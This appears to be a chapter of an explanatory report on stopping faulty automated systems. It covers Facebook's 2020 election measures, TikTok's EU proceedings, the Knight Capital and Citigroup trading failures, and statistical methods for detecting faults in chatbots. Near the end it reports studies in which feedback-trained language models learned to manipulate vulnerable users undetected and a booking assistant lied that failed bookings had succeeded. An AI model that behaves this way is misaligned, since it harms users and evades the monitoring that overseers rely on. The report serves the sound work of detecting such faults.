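A chronological feed might not have helped Facebook in October 2021. The fault was that unreliable posts were reaching too many people, and the election experiment suggests that chronological order can have the same effect. But that experiment probably made the chronological feed look worse than it is, because it compared the feed with an unusually strict ranking. At the time, Facebook had temporarily changed its normal ranking to show less untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors estimate that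 this cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin.

A ranking's effects on users may also last after it is turned off. *Counterfactual assessment* describes a seven-week experiment on X in which people who moved from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted towards more conservative opinions. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

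### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's temporary changes were a partial shut-off that it had prepared in advance. Before the 2020 election, its staff developed 63 "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts, according to an unpublished draft by congressional investigators posted on Just Security (2023). Many worked as throttles. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that Facebook limited group members to 100 invitations a day, and later to 30. Facebook also reduced the visibility of posts that its software rated as likely to incite violence, and lowered the confidence level required for software to delete a post before a person had reviewed it.

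The spread of misinformation fell steeply over the period. González-Bailón and colleagues counted posts that fact-checkers had rated false and that users had reshared at least 100 times. The number of these posts fell by about 90% between July 1 and December 1, 2020, while the number of all posts shared that widely fell by about 30%. The false posts also spread less far while the measures were in force:

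| Period | Measures | Average reshares per false post |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 9, 2020 | Few | 770 |
| October 9 to December 10 | Many | 495 |
| December 10 to January 1 | Fewer | 572 |
| After January 1, 2021 | Many again | 534 |

The averages fell, rose and fell again as the measures changed, which suggests that the measures worked. But the number of false posts had been declining since the summer, before most of the measures began. The dates in the table are also approximate, because Meta refused to give its academic co-authors more details. Facebook introduced many measures at once, and Lazer told Northeastern University that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

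Facebook relaxed as many as 22 of the measures at some point after the election. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) wrote that the company had tied some of them to signals such as spikes in user reports of posts, and turned those measures off gradually as the signals returned to normal. The signals gave too little warning of the attack on the Capitol. On January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the building, users reported incitement to violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Fortune (2021) reports that managers approved several more measures at emergency meetings that day, after the rioters had begun to enter the building.

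An internal Facebook analysis, quoted by Fortune, concluded that an early focus on "individual violations" had made the company miss "the harm in the broader network" of groups claiming that the election was stolen. Facebook had removed the first large group on November 5, when it had more than 360,000 members, and supporters moved to other groups.

Facebook and its former employees disagree about why the measures ended. Frances Haugen, a product manager who leaked the documents, said Facebook wanted "to prioritize growth over safety". Facebook replied that the measures were too blunt for everyday use. Its limit on posts passed along by a chain of two or more people, for example, slowed harmless posts as much as inflammatory ones. Congressional investigators, writing on Just Security, found that bold measures at social media companies met resistance for political reasons more often than for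 explicitly financial ones. Facebook maintains, though no one can test the claim, that stricter controls before January 6 would not have helped.

### TikTok in the European Union

On April 24, 2024, TikTok voluntarily suspended a faulty feature, two days after the European Commission threatened to suspend it. The feature was a rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a separate version of the app launched that month in France and Spain. Adults could earn points for watching videos, liking posts or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers, Euronews (2024) reports. The Commission feared that this would encourage addictive behaviour. It opened formal proceedings and said it intended to use interim measures, which are temporary orders made before a case is decided.

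On August 5, the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU, 105 days after the case opened (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The Commission could act quickly because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of certain new features before launch, and TikTok had not submitted an assessment. The Commission therefore did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted. TikTok could also remove the programme without changing how it ranked videos.

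The case against TikTok's main recommender has moved far more slowly. The European Commission opened its first formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing features including endless scrolling and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

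On November 6, 2026, the Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time about how TikTok ranks videos. It said that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Officials said the finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said TikTok's own remedies did not work, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

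The Commission wants TikTok's recommender to learn from what users explicitly say they want instead of from signals such as how long they watch a video. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine and challenge the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual global revenue.

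## Why can trading systems be stopped in seconds, and why was Knight Capital not?

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program that sent its orders to stock exchanges ran out of control for 45 minutes. A simple automatic limit could have stopped the program within seconds. Every order has a quantity and usually a price, so software can check these against a limit before the order reaches the market, and nobody has to judge what the order means. Knight used such limits elsewhere in the firm, but it had none that could halt this program, and it had never told its staff when to disconnect it.

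### Forty-five minutes

The program, SMARS, was a router that took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was complete. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, the trouble began with Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A counter stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything switched it on.

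In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. The flag was a yes-or-no marker on each order. Staff installed the new code over several days, a few servers at a time, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg there.

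The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the function that was about to fail. The system had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

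When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth received 212 customer orders and began rapidly sending child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers already had their shares but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their main monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them and gave no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

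Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was reasonable, since the newest change is often the cause, but it made matters worse because the old code on those servers still included Power Peg, and further customer orders now triggered it there too. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version is sound, as Facebook's engineers also found with a bug that had been in their code since 2019.

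By the time Knight stopped it, the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although the final figure also depended on what happened to the positions afterwards.

Knight detected the fault within moments, or before it began if the emails count. Most of the 45 minutes was delay in deciding to stop the system. Staff tried to understand the fault first, although they could have disconnected the router, SMARS, without a diagnosis. They had reason to hesitate, because SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would also have stopped customer orders that were going through normally. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance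 on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Limits before the order leaves

Knight had given the 33 Account a limit of $2 million. Over 45 minutes, the unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Staff were supposed to know the limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. One of Knight's trading groups did have software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

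A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the router's trades averaged an ordinary size of about 100 shares and only their total was excessive. Trading firms therefore use several limits together.

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares at about $10 each. Before any order leaves, software can reject it if the price is far from the market's or the quantity is unusually large. It can also block further child orders once they total 1,000 shares. SMARS lacked this check, which would have caught the fault directly. A throttle can disable a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times. A capital threshold covers the whole firm. Once the firm's total exposure reaches, say, $50 million, software blocks any order that would increase it, whichever program sent the order.

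If these limits fail, someone can cancel every open order or disconnect the system from the market. Exchanges also reject orders above their own size limits, and EU rules require a broker that lets clients trade through its connection to apply limits that the clients cannot change.

US rules already required some of these controls in 2012. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent two kinds of order:

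- orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker itself;
- erroneous orders, meaning those outside appropriate price or size limits, either singly or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates.

The broker chooses the numbers. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

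Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate saying only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading began on Monday. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

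The EU has more detailed rules for an emergency stop. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately in an emergency, on every trading venue they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest. It must have a policy on using the kill functionality and test its emergency arrangements every year. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must disable the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

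Monitoring systems must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit. Microsoft and OpenAI instead set their deadlines for the response.

The regulation's chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* also requires that compliance staff always have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor the trading, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its communication channels, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

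### The position stays

Kill functionality works only on orders that have not yet gone through. Knight's router left the firm with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, the firm had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Stopping the router did not undo these positions, much as freezing a learning system does not erase what it has already learned.

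Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of those positions. Closing them required more trading, and selling a large block of shares tends to push the price down before the seller has finished. This is why the EU regulation requires firms to have a plan for managing leftover positions and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

A stop can also create an unwanted position if it blocks only one of two linked orders. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from an account at another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

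Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and entered an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning and cost the firm $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The exchange's limit had worked as intended both times, but Citigroup's monitoring software did not show that the orders belonged together.

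### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, the same Citigroup firm sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which looked right because a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing price with −1, displaying a total of −58,000,000.

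At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 "hard" blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were "soft", and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling through the list. One of these should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the software could not find the figure. A final pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

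The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced what happened to the 349 orders in the basket. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these figures:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
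| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The controls thus stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the amount sold to $1.4 billion, still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

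Selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting to see a position of just over $1 billion in one direction, and saw $800 million in the other, growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything that remained at 09:10:30. The trader had taken about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to decide what to do and stop the selling.

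Within six seconds of the start, the trading system had produced 284 alerts, one for each oversized order. The team that usually watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. When the market fell, the covering desk's staff rang other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. A rule that alerts must appear within five seconds would have made no difference here, because nobody acted on the early alerts.

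One more hard block would have prevented the episode. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used software that cancelled any basket above a total value, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had no such block. Citigroup added one 11 days after the mistake. It also tightened a control that suspended sales of a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

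At both Knight and Citigroup, a machine produced the relevant message early, but the losses grew because the people who received it did not act on it. Better detection software alone would not have solved the problem at either firm. The limits that worked at Citigroup were those that took effect without anyone having to read a message.

### Algorithms that learn

The failures of Knight's router and Citigroup's selling algorithm did not involve learning. Pre-trade limits should also work on algorithms that learn, because the limits check each order regardless of how the system arrived at it. If an algorithm tries to buy a hundred times too many shares, the same limit will stop it whether the cause is a typing error or the previous night's training.

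Learning is a bigger problem for testing. EU rules require firms to test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, advises firms to consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. Under that guidance, a firm that updated a trading model every five hours, as often as Cursor can update its coding model, should consider retesting it about five times a day.

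ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its algorithm only when an update raises the average order size by more than 5%, and each daily update raises it by 1%. No update triggers a test, but after 30 days the average order is about 35% larger. The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested instead of with the previous day's.

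Some firms already use reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional program then turns into orders, often without a person in between. ESMA expects these firms to account for the risks of such signals when they set their limits. A trader should not be able to override a hard block alone, or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA also expects software to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check Knight lacked in 2012.

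Limits at each firm may not be enough if many firms' algorithms react in the same way. Each could stay within its own limits while together they drove the market down. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this possibility in the speech *Agents of change*, about AI agents that devise and carry out trades. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, Breeden said, but that could change quickly. Breeden asked whether markets would need something like a kill switch for all such trading, comparable to the circuit breakers that pause a market after a steep fall, and said it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

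### Why chatbots are harder to limit

A trading firm can measure its losses as they happen. When Citigroup's trader opened the risk screen, one number was wrong by nearly $1.9 billion, and the trader saw within moments that something had to stop. OpenAI's staff had no comparable number to check when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

Software could also check the router's output against a written instruction. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router buys 100,000, simple arithmetic exposes the mistake. Software can't determine a safe answer in the same way when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job. A company can use a second model to score the chatbot's answers for harm, but the score is an estimate and can be wrong, as it was in Kongsilp's simulated shop.

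Incentives also differ. Knight's router gave some other traders worse prices, but most of the known loss was Knight's own, so the firm had a strong incentive to set a limit that worked. The harm from a bad chatbot answer falls mainly on the user. It may appear weeks later, and the company may never hear of it.

Some trading controls also work on systems that learn from users, as long as there is something to count. A limit on repeated messages would have stopped the loop that Tay got stuck in when it returned by accident, and Bing's turn limit worked in a similar way. Limits also suit AI agents that spend money, issue refunds or delete files. A shop could cap the refunds its assistant grants in an hour, and if the assistant learned from happy customers to refund everyone, it would soon hit the cap. But if it learned to flatter customers or recommend products that don't exist, the refund total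 would look normal.

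## How quickly can a fault be detected?

In theory, software that checked every answer from a busy chatbot could detect in a little over an hour that the rate of harmful answers had doubled. This assumes that the software recognises a harmful answer immediately, and that someone knows how often the chatbot gives one when it is working normally. Neither was true of GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI took about three days to recognise.

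Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations arrive one after another, something changes at an unknown moment, and a rule must raise the alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. A more sensitive rule catches faults sooner but gives more false alarms, so statisticians look for the rule with the shortest delay for a given number of false alarms.

### Adding up the evidence

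The first rules for detecting faults came from factories. Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the chart can be very slow to catch a small change because it ignores all earlier measurements. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements, a method now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

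Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a day. When it is healthy, 0.1% of them are harmful, and a fault raises this to 0.2%. The log-likelihood ratio, l(X), measures how strongly each answer points to a fault. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the fault to its probability when the chatbot is healthy. A harmful answer is twice as likely under the fault, so it scores ln 2, or about 0.693. A harmless answer is slightly less likely (99.8% against 99.9%), so it scores about −0.001.

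CUSUM keeps a running total, W, of these scores. After the nth answer the total is

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + l(X(n)))

and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, b. The "max" keeps the total from dropping below zero. Without it, a long healthy period would push the total far down, and a later fault would have to make up the difference first.

A healthy chatbot gives about one harmful answer in every 1,000. That answer adds 0.69 to the total and the 999 harmless ones subtract 1.00, so the total keeps falling back to zero. With the fault, the chatbot gives two harmful answers in every 1,000, which add 1.39. The harmless ones still subtract about 1.00, so the total rises by about 0.39.

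Even a healthy chatbot will occasionally give enough harmful answers in a short time to reach the threshold. The average number of answers between such false alarms is called the average run length, A. If the company accepts one false alarm a year, A is 365 million answers. Setting the threshold at ln A, which is 19.7 here, keeps false alarms at least that rare. It would then take 29 harmful answers in quick succession to set off the alarm.

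A survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrates the choice of threshold with a series of noisy measurements. At the 500th observation, their average rises by a tenth of their standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be quicker, but it gives a false alarm at the 112th observation. Sixty observations take two months at one a day, or one second at 60 a second.

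### The shortest possible delay

During a fault, the total climbs by an average of D per answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the faulty distribution from the healthy one, a measure of how easily the observations tell the two states apart. If the harmful share is p in health and q under the fault, then

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, D is 0.001386 − 0.000999, or about 0.000387. The total starts near zero and gains D with each answer, so it reaches the detection threshold, ln A, after about ln(A)/D answers. With ln A at 19.7, that is about 51,000 answers, which the chatbot gives in 73 minutes.

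Another rule would hardly shorten the delay. Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no rule with the same average run length can have a worst-case average delay much below ln(A)/D, and that CUSUM comes as close to this limit as any rule can. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The formula ln(A)/D is an approximation that becomes more accurate as A grows.

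The size of the fault matters far more than the choice of rule. In each row below, the company has tuned CUSUM to the fault in question:

| Harmful share under the fault | Answers until the alarm | Time | Extra harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 4.1 million | 4 days | about 400 |
| 0.2% | 51,000 | 73 minutes | about 50 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 2 minutes | about 13 |

The mildest fault does the most extra harm before the alarm sounds. When the extra harm per answer is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect the fault, so the total extra harm roughly doubles.

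Accepting more false alarms speeds up detection only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of A. A company that accepted one false alarm a month instead of one a year would detect the doubling about nine minutes sooner.

### Poor measurements

D depends on what the software measures. If a monitor counts slurs and the chatbot begins to flatter its users, the count stays the same, so D is zero and the monitor never raises an alarm, however many answers the chatbot gives.

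An imperfect measure slows detection. Suppose the company uses a second model to judge the answers, and this model catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Most of its flags are mistakes because harmless answers are far more common. If harmful answers double, the flagged share rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and detecting the change takes about 550,000 answers, or 13 hours. Staff who judged perfectly but could read only 10,000 answers a day would need nearly four days, so in this example the model is faster despite its errors.

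*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested how quickly software can detect that a language model has started making things up as it writes. The detectors used 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of one). If one false alarm per 100 tokens is accepted, the theoretical minimum delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens, about the length of the average fabricated passage, and missed more than two thirds of the fabrications altogether. Itkin attributes most of the gap between the detectors and the theoretical limit to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements.

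A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a token, a text or a conversation. The texts in Itkin's data averaged about 120 tokens, so a monitor that is allowed to misfire on 1% of texts can misfire on only about 0.01% of tokens. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts the share of safe conversations that a monitor wrongly flags. A rate of 1% might suit software that interrupts single conversations. On a service with a million safe conversations a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be useless as a warning that the whole system has gone wrong.

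### Late labels

CUSUM cannot use an answer until someone or something has labelled it harmful or harmless. A slur can be labelled at once, but bad financial advice may take months to cause harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for medical predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a longer range for fraud, 30 to 180 days.

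*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated late labels for a mental-health classifier that gradually got worse. An alarm sounded if precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, it sounded soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late, it never sounded. The simulation lasted only about five weeks, so almost no month-late labels arrived before it ended.

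Late labels are especially a problem for a system that keeps changing. If it took 30 days to learn whether an answer was correct, a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's can be, could be 144 versions newer by then.

A company without labels can still watch for changes in what users ask, but such changes may be harmless. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for change was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

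Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore test whether a change has made an earlier decision materially worse than the best alternative. In their example, the old boundary between two police districts remains the best one if demand for police grows evenly across the city, but it may not if demand moves to one neighbourhood. An ordinary change detector could react to both changes, while theirs is meant to react only to the second.

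Another option is to collect a few true labels and use software to predict the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the true and predicted labels to estimate how far the error rate has risen. It raises an alarm only when even a cautious estimate exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

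### Clusters and moving baselines

The million-answer example treats answers as independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that real answers depend on earlier turns, users' feedback and changing sources. Suppose harmful answers come in runs of ten, because a user who gets one asks for more. Their overall share is still 0.1%, but three runs close together would reach the threshold. The alarm would sound every few hours instead of once a year.

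The company could reduce the problem by counting each conversation once. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that versions of CUSUM for dependent observations can also approach the shortest possible delay. But someone has to describe the dependence correctly first.

In a live-learning system, the healthy baseline also moves. For example, users might begin to ask harder medical questions, so that the harmful share settles at 0.15% even though nothing is wrong with the chatbot. CUSUM's total, when tuned to detect a doubling, climbs whenever the share exceeds about 0.144%, so there would be several false alarms a day. Recalculating the baseline from recent data would stop them, but a fault that grew slowly enough would then become part of the baseline, just as a series of small recalibrations can go undetected by a trading firm's tests.

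Sometimes there is no healthy baseline to compare against. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a decline that began with the first turn of a conversation, leaving no earlier period to use as a reference. In one replay, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate its threshold allowed. Removing the background decline did not fully solve the problem. With it removed, a CUSUM rule developed on one model caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third.

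### Monitoring without an end date

A company can avoid the moving baseline by testing whether the error rate exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of last week's rate. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that works like a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets before each answer that the system's error rate is above 10%. Each answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, ε is the 10% limit, and λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is 2, an error multiplies the money by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. The game is fair at an error rate of exactly 10%, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. At a lower error rate, the gambler loses money on average.

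In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £10 is at most one in ten, however long the gambler plays. So if the alarm sounds at £10, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 10%. Statisticians call this guarantee "anytime-valid". CUSUM does not offer it, because even with an average run length of a year, a false alarm is certain to come eventually. If the error rate jumps to 30% at the start, the betting alarm still sounds after about 15 answers.

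A fault takes longer to detect after a long healthy period. Timans and colleagues set the bet to zero while the average error rate so far is below the limit, which protects the gambler's money. But if the error rate jumps from 5% to 30% after 1,000 answers, the average takes about 250 more answers to rise above a 10% limit, and betting doesn't resume until then. An average over the last 50 answers would pass the limit about 10 answers after the jump, but a short window makes false alarms more likely.

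Timans and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that received more and more unfamiliar pictures, on satellite photographs taken after the classifier's training period, and on a ship's turbine that slowly wore out. They set both the error limit and the permitted chance of a false alarm at 10%. A simple running average of the errors was faster than the betting rule but gave too many false alarms. The betting rule was the fastest of the rules that stayed within the false-alarm limit. The method needs the correct label after every decision, so late labels would delay this alarm too.

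A related method checks whether the world still behaves as a model predicts. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, tested it in 925 simulated cases, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. They allowed false alarms in at most 5% of runs, and none of the cases without a fault exceeded this limit. A rule given the truth in advance raised an alarm in roughly 210,000 runs. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these, and two older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

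One test shows how averaging can hide a fault. A simulated agent moved left or right along a line, and the model predicted that each move would succeed 75% of the time. But a wind raised the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowered it to 55% for moves to the left. The agent moved in both directions equally often, so the average was still 75%, and a monitor that pooled the two directions could not detect the wind. In the tests of this kind, having the monitor also record the agent's position nearly doubled the number of faults it caught.

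### Harm to a few users

Averages can hide harm to people in the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment the chatbot acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging harmful urges such as drug use. Those users' background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

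Attempts to prevent such behaviour sometimes made it harder to notice. In another experiment, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

These users were simulated, and their weaknesses were fairly easy to read from their notes. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model cannot tell users apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the writer was at fault.

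The model became more likely to side with everyone. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, it sided with writers who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking it to be honest did not measurably reduce this effect. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model's behavior mostly matched what Williams and colleagues had found: it sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the general shift toward siding with everyone, but a test that separated writers who were at fault from those who were not did.

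An average of the right measure will show a fault that affects everyone, but it may not show one concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's million daily answers go to susceptible users, and a fault raises the harmful share of those answers from 0.1% to 1%. The harmful share of all answers rises only to 0.118%. A CUSUM rule tuned to that small rise would take about 31 hours to detect it. The rule tuned to a doubling would almost certainly miss it, because that rule's total climbs only when the share exceeds 0.144%.

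If the company monitored the susceptible users separately, it would need only about 1,100 of their answers, which would take 81 minutes. It could also divide all its users into 50 groups of this size and monitor each one, while still accepting only one false alarm a year in total. Detection would then take about 101 minutes.

So monitoring many groups takes little extra time, but the company has to know which groups to monitor. If it divided users by country, for example, susceptible users would be spread across every group and the harm would be as diluted as before. General-purpose tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of conversation the model trained on, which usually only the company can do.

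## What does a false alarm cost, and where should the threshold lie?

A false alarm may take away an hour of learning, or a companion that some users will grieve for. A company choosing an alarm threshold has to weigh that loss against the harm a real fault does while the evidence builds up. A simple model of the trade-off suggests that lowering the threshold saves surprisingly little time, and that better measurement saves far more.

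### What a mistaken stop takes away

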